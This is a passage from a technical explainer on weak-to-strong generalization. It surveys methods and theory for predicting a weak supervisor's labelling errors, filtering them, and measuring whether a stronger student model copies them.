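Finally, test the predictor on a different dataset. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this for the errors of 15 language models on 20 benchmarks. One predictor used ratings of what each question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. Another used word embeddings, and the third was a Llama model fine-tuned on the questions. These are the average AUROCs, with more weight on the more accurate models:

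| Test items | Rated demands | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The embeddings probably let the predictor recognise which benchmark a question came from, and so estimate how often the model tended to be right on that benchmark. This works for new questions from a familiar benchmark but not for questions from a new one.

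Some predictors transfer better. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear predictors on the hidden states of models that had just read trivia questions, and these also predicted success on other factual datasets. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on MMLU that read the answers as well as the questions. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, it ranked items as well as one trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both. However, its probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the other predictor, until the researchers readjusted them with 5% of the TriviaQA data.

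### Filtering labels with a trust function

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used error prediction to clean a weak supervisor's labels. Their trust function is a small neural network that takes the supervisor's hidden state at the end of its answer as input and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Training it requires gold labels, but these can come from another dataset. For knowledge questions, they trained it on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. For maths, they also trained it on different datasets from those they applied it to, and for chess they used separate Lichess puzzles for training and application.

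For the highlighted supervisors, the AUROC was 0.92 on knowledge questions, 0.83 to 0.84 on maths and 0.91 on chess. The knowledge figure is an average over five datasets, with scores above 0.99 on three and scores of 0.85 and 0.76 on the other two. The near-perfect scores are surprising for a supervisor that gets only 52.6% of the test questions right. They may partly reflect public questions that the supervisor saw during its original training.

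The researchers then kept the labels with the highest trust scores and trained students on them. For comparison, they trained other students on the same number of unfiltered labels or gold labels. These are the students' accuracies, in percent:

| Supervisor and student | Task | Before training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B, OLMo2 13B | Knowledge | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
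| Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 14B | Knowledge | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B | Maths (AIME) | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Gemma3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | Maths (MATH-500) | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| OLMo2 1B, OLMo2 13B | Chess | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 14B | Chess | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

In 13 of the 20 main comparisons, students trained on filtered labels did better than students trained on gold labels or were statistically indistinguishable from them. Students trained on gold labels did better in the other seven.

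PGR would hide most of the benefit in the first row. Because that supervisor's accuracy is 43.1%, the student would have a PGR of 0.81 with no training, compared with 0.83 after training on unfiltered labels and 0.99 after training on filtered labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring gains from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's.

In the last row, the student scored higher with filtered labels than with gold labels mainly because of which puzzles the filter kept. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's moves on those puzzles with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost as high as with the supervisor's moves and higher than the 39.9% from official solutions to randomly chosen puzzles. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, but that can't be the whole explanation, because unfiltered labels on equally easy puzzles gave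 only 35.9%. So a student's improvement after filtering is a poor measure of how much the wrong labels hurt it.

The trust function did not transfer to a different task format. When the researchers trained it on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, its AUROC was 0.56.

A developer must also decide how many labels to keep. In the knowledge experiments, the researchers used gold labels to set this number, which a developer without them couldn't do. They suggest checking a small gold-labelled sample from the new dataset instead. If $n$ items in the sample score above some threshold, and a share $\hat{r}$ of them are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate above that threshold is at most

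$$\hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The developer picks the lowest threshold that keeps this bound under a target. With 300 items and 95% confidence, the second term is about 7 points, so the observed error rate must be below 3% to meet a 10% target. The bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee. In the researchers' test, the rule kept 16.1% of the labels, and the error rate among those labels stayed below the 10% target.

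### Finding groups of errors that people can describe

A predictor's score doesn't tell a developer what the errors have in common. Error slice discovery looks for groups of items that have a high error rate and a short description, such as "long prompts". Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, present a method for images with four steps:

1. A GPT model proposes attributes that may affect errors, such as lighting, background or whether something hides part of the object.
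2. The model draws up a list of possible tags for each attribute and assigns one to every image.
3. An algorithm checks single tags, then pairs, then larger combinations, and drops any group with fewer than ten images. Adding a tag can only shrink a group, so the algorithm can skip every combination that contains a dropped one.
4. The algorithm removes groups on which the classifier does better than on the broader group they came from, and ranks the rest from least to most accurate.

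The same steps would work for text if the tags described prompts. For L, "long prompt" would stand out. But small groups can also stand out by chance. R makes at least five errors in about 3.3% of groups of ten items, so about 33 of 1,000 such groups would look like problem areas. Searching for groups in one half of the data and measuring their error rates in the other half guards against this.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) starts from the errors instead. Its method applies to models that first predict concepts, such as whether a skin lesion is asymmetric, and then use these to choose an answer. It clusters the model's errors by the concepts behind them, which helps to explain why the model went wrong. However, clustering errors alone can't show that a group has a high error rate. For example, R makes 100 of its 400 errors on long prompts, and these could form a cluster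 even though R is no worse on long prompts than on short ones.

Groups without distinctive words can be harder to find. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to recognise groups of online comments from a language model's internal features. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for a simple classifier to recognise comments about women or Christians. For some groups based on readers' reactions, such as sadness or disagreement, classifiers improved little with fewer than 1,000 examples.

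### Predictable errors are easier to remove and easier to learn

Suppose a developer can check 500 of the supervisor's 2,000 labels and correct any errors. Checking L's long prompts would fix all 400 of its errors. Checking 500 of H's hard items would fix about 180, and checking any 500 of R's labels would fix about 100. Accuracy would rise from 80% to 100% for L, 89% for H and 85% for R. Discarding suspect labels takes less work than correcting them, but discarding all of L's long prompts would leave the student with no long prompts to learn from.

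Finding the most errors isn't always the best way to improve a model. Nakaya and colleagues compared ways of choosing images for people to label in a dataset of driving scenes. Choosing images with unusual internal features found 8,642 errors per 100 images, while their own method, which also estimated how much each error mattered, found 8,320. The retrained model was still 0.3 points better with their method. However, their method did no better with the correct internal features than with features shuffled between images, so the error predictor may not explain the advantage.

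If nobody removes the errors, the student may learn the pattern that made them predictable. AUROC is an imperfect guide to this risk. For example, a supervisor might be wrong on 40% of the items in one half of the data and never wrong in the other. Predicting errors from which half an item is in would then give an AUROC of 0.81. But the correct label is more common than the wrong one in both halves, so the idealised student from earlier, which learns the most common label in each group, would get everything right.

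Another supervisor is wrong on 60% of the items in a group that makes up a tenth of the data, and on about 16% of the rest. Group membership predicts these errors with an AUROC of only 0.625, but the student would learn the wrong answer for the whole group because most of the group's labels are wrong. Whether a real student would learn those errors also depends on the student and how it trains.

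## Measure whether the student learns the errors

A predictor with the right features may find a pattern in the supervisor's errors that the student never learns. Error learnability is how readily a particular student, trained with a particular method, learns to repeat the supervisor's errors on new items.

With yes/no labels, the supervisor's label $\tilde{y}$ is the true answer $y$ with a flip wherever the error indicator *e* is 1:

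$$\tilde{y} = y \oplus e$$

Here ⊕ means "flip the answer if *e* is 1". To repeat the supervisor's errors on items it hasn't seen, a student has to give answers that reflect *e* as well as *y*. If nothing the student can detect in the input is related to *e*, the flips are random noise to it.

### Why learnability depends on the student

A student that can use prompt length learns L's errors, while one without access to length can still recover the true answers. L's errors are the same in both cases, and length predicts them with the same AUROC of 0.97.

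Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to whoever has to use it. For a family $V$ of models, the usable information that the input $X$ carries about *e* is

$$I_V(X \to e) = H_V(e) - H_V(e \mid X)$$

$H_V(e)$ is the average number of bits per item that the best model in $V$ needs to encode *e* without the input, and $H_V(e \mid X)$ is the number it needs with the input. For L, the difference is 0.54 bits if some model in $V$ can use length, and 0 if none can.

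Their example is an encrypted message, which reveals as much as the plain text to a reader with unlimited computing power but is useless to a reader who can't break the cipher. Similarly, a supervisor's errors could follow a secret code based on the letters in the prompt. The prompt would determine every error, but no ordinary student could learn the pattern.

Processing the input can also create usable information. If someone added a word count to every prompt, the student that previously had no access to length could learn L's errors. Changing the prompt format can therefore change what a student copies, even if the labels stay the same.

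Li and Cai work out the effect exactly for a simple kind of student, a linear model on fixed features with unlimited data. The labels are numbers, and the supervisor's error $\delta$ splits into a part $\delta_{\parallel}$ that the student can represent and a part that it can't. Measured by average squared error,

$$\text{student's error} = \text{gold-trained student's error} + \lVert \delta_{\parallel} \rVert^2$$

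The student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and none of the rest. In the two cases, supervisors with the same average error produce students that differ by a factor of two, and the only difference between the cases is whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisor's error. The formula also suggests a practical way to measure inherited error, by comparing the student with a copy trained on gold labels.

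### Agreement on items the supervisor got wrong

The most direct measure of copying is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats. Both label the same held-out items, and the experimenter counts how often the student gives the same wrong label as the supervisor. The idealised student from earlier, which learns each group's most common label, would repeat all 400 of L's errors and none of R's, H's or C's.

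Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if the students share some of the supervisors' errors. Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate and its student agrees with it on 85% of test items. At most 80 points of that agreement can come from items the supervisor got right. At least five points must come from the 20% it got wrong, so the student shares at least a quarter of the supervisor's errors.

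They also found that larger students agreed with a supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. This was surprising because larger models have more capacity to imitate.

A student can make the same error as its supervisor without learning it from the labels. A yes/no item has only one wrong answer, so any mistake the student makes on an item the supervisor got wrong counts as agreement. Some items are also hard for both models.

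The students' own mistakes could explain why larger students agree less with their supervisors' errors. A student as small as its supervisor is nearly the same model and would share many of its errors even after training on gold labels. A larger student would make fewer mistakes of its own, so agreement on wrong items would fall with size even if all students imitated their supervisors equally. Burns and colleagues didn't report the matching agreement rates for gold-trained students, so the trend alone doesn't show that larger students imitate less.

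### Subtracting the agreement of a gold-trained student

The remedy is to measure how often a gold-trained student agrees with the supervisor on the same wrong items, and subtract:

$$\text{excess agreement} = P(\text{student agrees} \mid e=1) - P(\text{gold-trained student agrees} \mid e=1)$$

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 400 held-out items. The student repeats the supervisor's error on 140 of the 400, and the gold-trained student makes the same error on 90 of the 400. The excess is 50 items, or 12.5 percentage points. If only the student repeats the error on 80 items and only the gold-trained student does on 30, the 95% interval runs from about 7.5 to 17.5 points.

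Noisy labels can also make a student worse in general. Suppose a gold-trained student errs on 10% of all items, and one trained on a limited number of R's labels errs on 15%. The second student's excess agreement with R's errors is 5 points, although R's errors have no pattern to copy. To detect this, the experimenter can check whether the student also got worse on items that the supervisor labelled correctly. Here the error rate rises by 5 points on those items too, so the difference between the two increases is 0.

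Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted test items by whether the supervisor and a student trained on gold labels answered them correctly. They paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and tested each pair on 15 yes/no tasks. On items where the supervisor was wrong and the gold-trained student was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's error the rest of the time, about 28%. On items where the supervisor was right and the gold-trained student was wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time.

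Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge the student gained from the supervisor. But some of it may be chance variation between training runs, since a second gold-trained student would probably get some of those items right and some of the others wrong. The 28% may overstate copying for the same reason. One way to separate the effects is to train two students on gold labels, using one to select the items and the other as the baseline.

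The test items must be new to the student, because a student can memorise individual wrong labels without learning any pattern in them. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) distinguishes the two by comparing how likely a network is to give an item's assigned label when trained with and without that item. If the label is likely only when the item is in the training data, the network has memorised it. A network that is likely to give a wrong label even without training on the item has learned the error from other items.

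The study used the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, and artificial labels with the same confusion matrix. A smaller share of the wrong human labels than of the wrong artificial labels had low memorisation scores. This shows that networks respond differently to the two kinds of error, but not that they repeat human errors more often than artificial ones on new images. A low score can mean either that the network learned the label from other items or that it never learned the label.

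### The learning curve for the error indicator

Agreement shows whether a student copied the errors, but not how easily it could learn them. To measure that, the experimenter can train fresh copies of the student to predict *e* directly, using 100 items, then 200, 400 and so on, and plot the AUROC on held-out items.

This differs from the error prediction in the previous section because the model must be the student itself, with the same starting weights, input and training method. The curve should stay near 0.5 for R and rise to 0.97 for L as soon as the student learns that length matters.

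The curve is most informative when compared with one for the true labels. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2020) proposes that a network withstands wrong labels better if its architecture suits the true rule more than the rule behind the errors. An architecture suits a rule better if the network needs fewer examples to learn it. A student that needs 200 examples to learn the task and 5,000 to learn the error pattern should therefore withstand the errors better than a student with those numbers reversed.

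Their experiments also show that a student network can copy the errors in its labels and still contain the information needed for the right answers. They trained a network to find the largest number of connections that any point in a graph has, but added random amounts averaging 10 to the training labels. The network's answers were far off, but its internal features still had a clear linear relationship with the true answers. A simple model trained on those features with a few gold labels could then recover the true answers.

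Training on *e* can miss errors that a student would copy. Suppose the true answer depends on whether one number is positive, but the supervisor uses the sign of a different number, and the two signs match on 80% of items. A linear student can copy the supervisor perfectly by using the same number. But *e* is 1 when the signs differ, and no linear score can pick out those items. If the numbers are spread symmetrically around zero, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. It's therefore worth plotting a third curve that shows how well a student trained on the supervisor's labels predicts the supervisor's labels on new items.

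Conversely, a student could detect that H makes more errors on hard items without copying those errors. The learning curve for *e* measures whether the student can detect the pattern, and excess agreement measures whether it copies the errors.

### The code length of the errors

Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") summarizes a whole learning curve in one number. Imagine that one person has the full table of items and another has only the inputs. The first person sends the values of *e* in order. Before each one, both people train identical copies of the student on the values sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next value. If the student gave the actual value a probability of $p$, sending it takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The total is

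$$L(e_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{i-1}(e_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the student's prediction after training on the first $i-1$ items. A student that learns the error pattern early has a short code, because it predicts most of the remaining values well.

If the student started with the correct error rate for each group, encoding the 2,000 values would take about 1,440 bits for R, 1,185 for H given difficulty, and 360 for L given prompt length. A real student also has to learn the pattern, which makes the code longer. For L, a predictor that already counts errors separately for long and short prompts needs only about 15 extra bits if it starts each count with one imaginary error and one imaginary correct label.

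A student that must first discover that length matters pays more. In this table, each student predicts a 20% error rate for every item until it discovers the pattern, and then switches to the correct rates for long and short prompts:

| Supervisor | When the student discovers the pattern | Code length | Bits above the final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | After 50 items | 388 | 27 |
| L | After 400 items | 578 | 217 |
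| L | Never | 1,444 | 0 |
| R | There is none | 1,444 | 0 |

The students in the first two rows end up with the same AUROC, but their code lengths differ by 190 bits.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a case where final accuracy was misleading. They trained small classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's internal features. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random tag and trained classifiers to predict those tags. With features from the lowest layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. The classifier could learn both, but it needed much more data to learn the random tags.

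Retraining the student after every item would take a lot of compute, so Voita and Titov send the labels in blocks. They encode the first block without learning, at one bit per item if there are two possible values. Then they train the student on everything sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. Their training sets grow from 0.1% of the data to 50%, roughly doubling each time. With only 2,000 items, it makes sense to start with a larger share.

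Large networks can serve as the predictor. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that one network encoded the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the bits needed without learning.

The last column of the table separates the cost of learning from what remains unpredictable afterwards. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this cost as the area between the learning curve and its final level. It matters which items determine that final level. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses the training labels, so a student that memorised all of R's errors would appear to have learned about 1,444 bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use held-out items instead:

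$$\text{excess description length} = L(e_{1:n}) - n \times \text{final loss per held-out item}$$

The expected value is provably 0 for completely random labels, however well the student memorises them. This version suits error learnability better, because copying the supervisor's errors matters on new items. For R, a student might still use a few bits to learn the overall error rate.

Excess description length shouldn't be used alone to rank supervisors, because a low value has two opposite explanations. The student may have found the pattern almost immediately, as in the first row of the table, or not at all. The total code length distinguishes these cases.

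Donoway and colleagues also point out that the result depends on the order of the items and on the training method, including the learning rate. To compare two supervisors, the experimenter should use the same student, settings and item orders for both, and average over several orders. Code length has the same weakness as the learning curve for *e*, because a student may copy the supervisor's labels even when it can't directly predict how they differ from the truth.

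### What happens when errors are easy or impossible to copy

Burns and colleagues tested the role of learnability by building errors that a student could certainly copy. They took a language model's internal features for SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained linear classifiers on them. The supervisor used only some of the features, while the student used the same ones and more, so the student could represent the supervisor's rule exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 items and labelled another 13,000. The researchers compared three kinds of labels:

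1. **Copyable errors.** When students trained on the supervisor's own labels, they were hardly more accurate than the supervisor. They agreed with it far more often than it was right, though not on every item.
2. **Random errors.** The researchers flipped gold labels at random until they were as accurate as the supervisor's. Students became much more accurate than these labels.
3. **Both.** The researchers took labels from a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some at random. Students reached about the accuracy of that supervisor before the flips.

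The mixed case is the most informative because the same student removed the random errors and kept the copyable ones. This result matches what Li and Cai later derived for linear students. But the experiment covers only one dataset, and the researchers chose the features to make copying possible. When a language model trains on another model's labels, the other model's rule may be much harder for it to represent.

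For whole language models, they compared six sets of labels with the same error rate. One came from an actual weak model. The others started from gold labels, with flips on:

- random items
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the items on which a gold-trained student was least confident
- the items on which it was most confidently correct

The PGR varied widely between the sets. The set with flips on the longest prompts is a more extreme version of L's labels, because every prompt above a certain length gets a wrong label.

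Another experiment made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's answer and asked for the student's opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The labels were the same, but the student could now read the supervisor's answer in the prompt instead of having to find a pattern in the supervisor's errors.

They also tried adding a confidence loss, a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the labels. This had raised the average PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks. With the weak answer in the prompt, the average was only 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, although the student improved on several tasks. A method may therefore fail when errors are easy to copy, even if it works when they are hard to copy. This result doesn't show whether people's errors will be easy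 for future models to copy.

### When students pick up the errors

A student can learn the task first and the supervisor's errors later, so the measured amount of copying depends on when training stops. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data. Memorising repeated items can't explain a fall this early, so the student was probably learning patterns in the errors that also applied to the test items.

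To estimate how much performance was lost, they measured accuracy on gold labels throughout training and picked the stopping point where it was highest. On language tasks, PGR at that point was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than when they chose the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels. For a reward model, which predicts which chatbot answers people prefer, the gain over the end of training was about 5 points. Picking the best of many noisy measurements slightly exaggerates these gains, and a developer without gold labels couldn't choose the stopping point this way.

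The confidence loss reduced this late decline. For large size gaps on language tasks, stopping at the best moment instead of relying on the weak labels raised the PGR by about 5 points with the confidence loss, compared with 15 under ordinary training. The loss also reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor's errors. This drop in agreement is better evidence about imitation than the trend with size, because it compares students of the same size that differ only in their training.

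The timing also depended on the kind of error. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved for a while before they began to fit its errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students fitted them much sooner. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. Researchers should therefore measure agreement at several points, since two supervisors that look alike early in training can look very different by the end.

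*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar sequence in a mathematical analysis of a simple image network that learns from an even simpler one. When data is plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training too long can make the student worse again. When data is scarce, the student fits the noise in the training examples, and how much data it has determines whether this harms its performance on new items.

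Later experiments with language models suggest that copying is still a problem on harder tasks. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong students overfit their supervisors' wrong labels on two maths benchmarks, across three families of models. It also reports that discarding wrong labels can leave a worse set of questions, so that students do poorly on hard ones. The paper's method improves both the labels and the questions, and raised the PGR as high as 100% for some models. Because it changes both, the improvement doesn't show how much of the original gap came from copied errors.

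EleutherAI had less success in reducing copying. Its researchers had a trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated this once. If the student had corrected many of the supervisor's errors, the new copy would have fewer to learn. But performance did not consistently improve. Removing the 10% of labels that conflicted most with a simple classifier on the student's internal features gave worse results than ordinary training. The confidence loss did better than the standard loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). These students were much smaller than those that benefited most in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

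In EleutherAI's explanation of copying, the supervisor's rule fits the labels better than the truth does, but the student's earlier training makes the truth easier to learn. More training on the same labels should then shift the student toward the supervisor's rule. Burns and colleagues similarly expect a student with unlimited labels to imitate its supervisor perfectly, but this holds only if the student can represent the supervisor's rule.

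## Relate the measures to what the student gains

When two supervisors are equally accurate, the most useful measure of their errors predicts which will produce the better student. Researchers have proposed several candidates, and nearly all depend on the student as well as the supervisor.

### Misfit and the gain under squared error

Misfit is the disagreement that remains between a trained student and its supervisor's labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur prove in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain conditions, a student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit.

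Their labels are numbers, and error is the average squared difference. The proof treats every way of labelling the items as a point in space, with the average squared difference as the squared distance between points. Let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the supervisor's labels and $V$ the set of labellings the student can represent. Training picks $s$, the point in $V$ closest to $g$. The theorem assumes that $f$ is in $V$ and that $V$ is convex, which means that a straight line between two points of $V$ stays inside $V$. The proof has three steps:

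1. Split the supervisor's error, writing $\langle a, b\rangle$ for the average product of $a$ and $b$ over the items:
$$\lVert g-f\rVert^2 = \lVert g-s\rVert^2 + \lVert s-f\rVert^2 + 2\langle g-s,\, s-f\rangle$$
2. Move a small fraction $t$ of the way from $s$ toward $f$. The new point is still in $V$, so it can't be closer to $g$ than $s$ is. The squared distance to $g$ changes by $2t\langle g-s, s-f\rangle + t^2\lVert s-f\rVert^2$, which therefore can't be negative. For tiny $t$ the second term is negligible, so $\langle g-s, s-f\rangle$ is at least 0.
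3. Drop that term from the first equation and rearrange:
$$\lVert s-f\rVert^2 \le \lVert g-f\rVert^2 - \lVert g-s\rVert^2$$

For example, suppose the student can represent only points on a horizontal line, and the truth is at (0, 0). A supervisor at (1, 2) has a squared error of 5. Its student lands at (1, 0), with an error of 1 and a misfit of 4. A supervisor at (2, 1) also has an error of 5, but its student has an error of 4 and a misfit of 1. So when two supervisors are equally accurate, the one whose labels the student fits less well produces the more accurate student.

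Charikar and colleagues tested this by predicting properties such as solubility on three datasets of molecules. The students' gains closely followed the misfit. The theorem also suggests choosing the student with the lowest value of supervisor error minus misfit, which for equally accurate supervisors means the highest misfit. This rule picked the best of eight students on two datasets. On the third, it picked a student with an error of 5.0, while the best had an error of 3.8. Choosing the student with the largest supervisor would have done equally well on the first two datasets and slightly better on the third.

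Misfit is known only after the student has trained, so it can't help anyone choose a supervisor before training. The selection rule also requires the supervisor's true error. A developer with enough gold labels to measure this error could use them to test the students directly.

A large misfit also does not guarantee a gain. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two networks, so that the supervisor had the better internal features, the student did worse than its supervisor by about the amount of the misfit. The same happened when they cut the pretraining data so much that the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one.

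Misfit can also be misleading when the student can't represent the truth. If the truth in the example moves up to (0, √2), even a gold-trained student has an error of 2. A supervisor one unit to the right of the truth and two units above it has an error of 5, as does a supervisor one unit to the right and two units below. Both produce the same student, at (1, 0), with an error of 3. But the misfit is 11.7 for the first supervisor and 0.3 for the second.

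Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove the need for a convex set that contains the truth. They average over the randomness in training both models, and obtain

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon$$

The extra term $\epsilon$ is zero when the student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. The student then gains by removing errors that vary between the supervisor's training runs, while errors common to every run remain. In one example with linear models, Xu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large student's predictions approach this average. In general, nobody can compute the average directly, but they suggest that an ensemble of supervisors can approximate it.

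With yes/no labels, the relationship between misfit and gain is simpler but weaker. Each disagreement either corrects one of the supervisor's errors or introduces a new one, so

$$\text{gain} = \text{share corrected} - \text{share newly wrong}$$
$$\text{misfit} = \text{share corrected} + \text{share newly wrong}$$

The idealised student from earlier, which learns the most common label in each group, disagrees with R on 20% of items and is right on all of them, so it gains 20 points of accuracy over R. It disagrees with L on 5% of items, the long prompts that L labels correctly, and is wrong on all of them, so it loses 5 points relative to L.

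### When correctly labelled neighbours correct errors

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains which of a supervisor's errors a student classifier can correct. The explanation relies on neighbours, which are similar inputs such as a film review and its paraphrases. Suppose the supervisor labels a review wrongly but labels many of its neighbours correctly. If the student tends to give neighbours the same answer, it can't copy the wrong label without also getting those neighbours wrong, so it fits the labels as a whole better by giving the right answer.

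Their measure of how well the two kinds of item connect is the expansion, $c$. If $c$ is 0.8, take any large enough group of correctly labelled items that a student might get right. If that group holds half of the correctly labelled items, it must have neighbours among more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on a share $\alpha$ of a class, with $\alpha$ below one half. Under some further conditions, a student that always gives neighbours the same answer satisfies

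$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

A larger $c$ tightens the bound. A version of the theorem also covers students that give most items the same answer as most of those items' neighbours.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule: a review is positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gets no label. The student was a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. These are its results on the labelled reviews, using the worst of five training runs and a tighter form of the bound:

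| True label | Supervisor's error | Expansion | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly indicated that the student would improve on the supervisor for negative reviews, and it gave no such guarantee for positive ones. But the supervisor's error rate was also three times as high on positive reviews, so we can't tell from two classes whether expansion or accuracy explains the difference. The expansion values are estimates, because the group with the worst expansion is too hard to find exactly.

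The gain also depends on the student. A classifier that only counts words could copy the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", so it would gain nothing from the same labels.

This theory also suggests when L's student might recover from L's errors. If a long prompt's neighbours are all long too, most of them have wrong labels and reinforce the error. If the neighbours include short versions of the same question, which L always labels correctly, a student that gives both versions the same answer could correct the error.

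### Overlap density

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* attributes the student's gains to items in the data that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one that only the student can use. Overlap density is the share of such items. The number of these items determines how much the student can learn about the hard pattern, because the supervisor's labels are unreliable on items that contain only that pattern.

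Overlap density is an alternative to explanations based on the supervisor's errors, since the supervisor could have the same accuracy on two datasets with very different overlap densities. But its mathematics builds on Lang and colleagues' theorem, with overlap items as the correctly labelled neighbours of the items that have only the hard pattern.

Nobody marks which items overlap, so the researchers estimate it from the supervisor's confidence and the items' features:

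1. Items on which the supervisor has low confidence count as hard-only.
2. Each remaining item gets a score for how closely its features align with those of some hard-only item.
3. Items with high scores count as overlap, and the rest as easy-only.

A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised a Llama model with eight billion on 19 language datasets. The experiments varied the share of overlap items in the training data, and the student's accuracy generally rose with that share. On some datasets it approached that of a student trained on gold labels, but on others it stayed near the supervisor's or fell below it, because there were too few overlap items or the method identified them poorly.

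These experiments don't hold label accuracy fixed. Overlap items are by definition ones the supervisor labels confidently, so adding more of them probably also makes the labels more accurate. A simulation gives more direct support for the mechanism. As overlap items increased, the student improved most on test items with only the hard pattern, where the supervisor had to guess.

### Errors the student inherits and errors it filters out

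As Li and Cai found, a linear student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Its error is $A$, the error of a gold-trained student, plus the inherited part, so

$$\text{gain} = \text{filtered error} - A$$

The student therefore beats its supervisor only if it filters out more error than its own limitations add.

Their two worlds show how much this matters. In each world, one supervisor has an error of 8 and another has an error of 2, and $A$ is 2:

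| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 8 | filtered | inherited |
| Error of 2 | inherited | filtered |
| Average supervisor error | 5 | 5 |
| Students' errors | 2 and 4 | 10 and 2 |
| Average student error | 3 | 6 |

On average, training reduces the error by 2 in the first world and raises it by 1 in the second.

Measures of how much the supervisors' errors have in common, such as the effective number of supervisors, can't predict the student's gain unless they are combined with information about the student. Suppose we know the average product of every pair of supervisors' errors, which plays the role that φ plays for yes/no labels. Li and Cai prove that the student's error could still be anywhere from $A$ to $A$ plus the supervisor's entire error, provided there are enough dimensions both inside and outside what the student can represent.

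The same problem affects anyone who combines several supervisors. Weights that minimise their combined error may nearly ignore a supervisor with a large error, even if the student would filter out that error and should rely on that supervisor most.

### Why unlabelled data can't settle a supervisor's value

The split into inherited and filtered error requires the truth. Li and Cai prove that unlimited unlabelled data can't replace it, using an example in which each item consists of three coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Supervisor 1 gives the label $2u+z+v$, and supervisor 2 gives $-2u+z-v$. The truth is either $\tfrac{1}{2}u+v$ or its exact opposite. These are the squared errors for supervisor 1:

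| | Truth is $\tfrac{1}{2}u+v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
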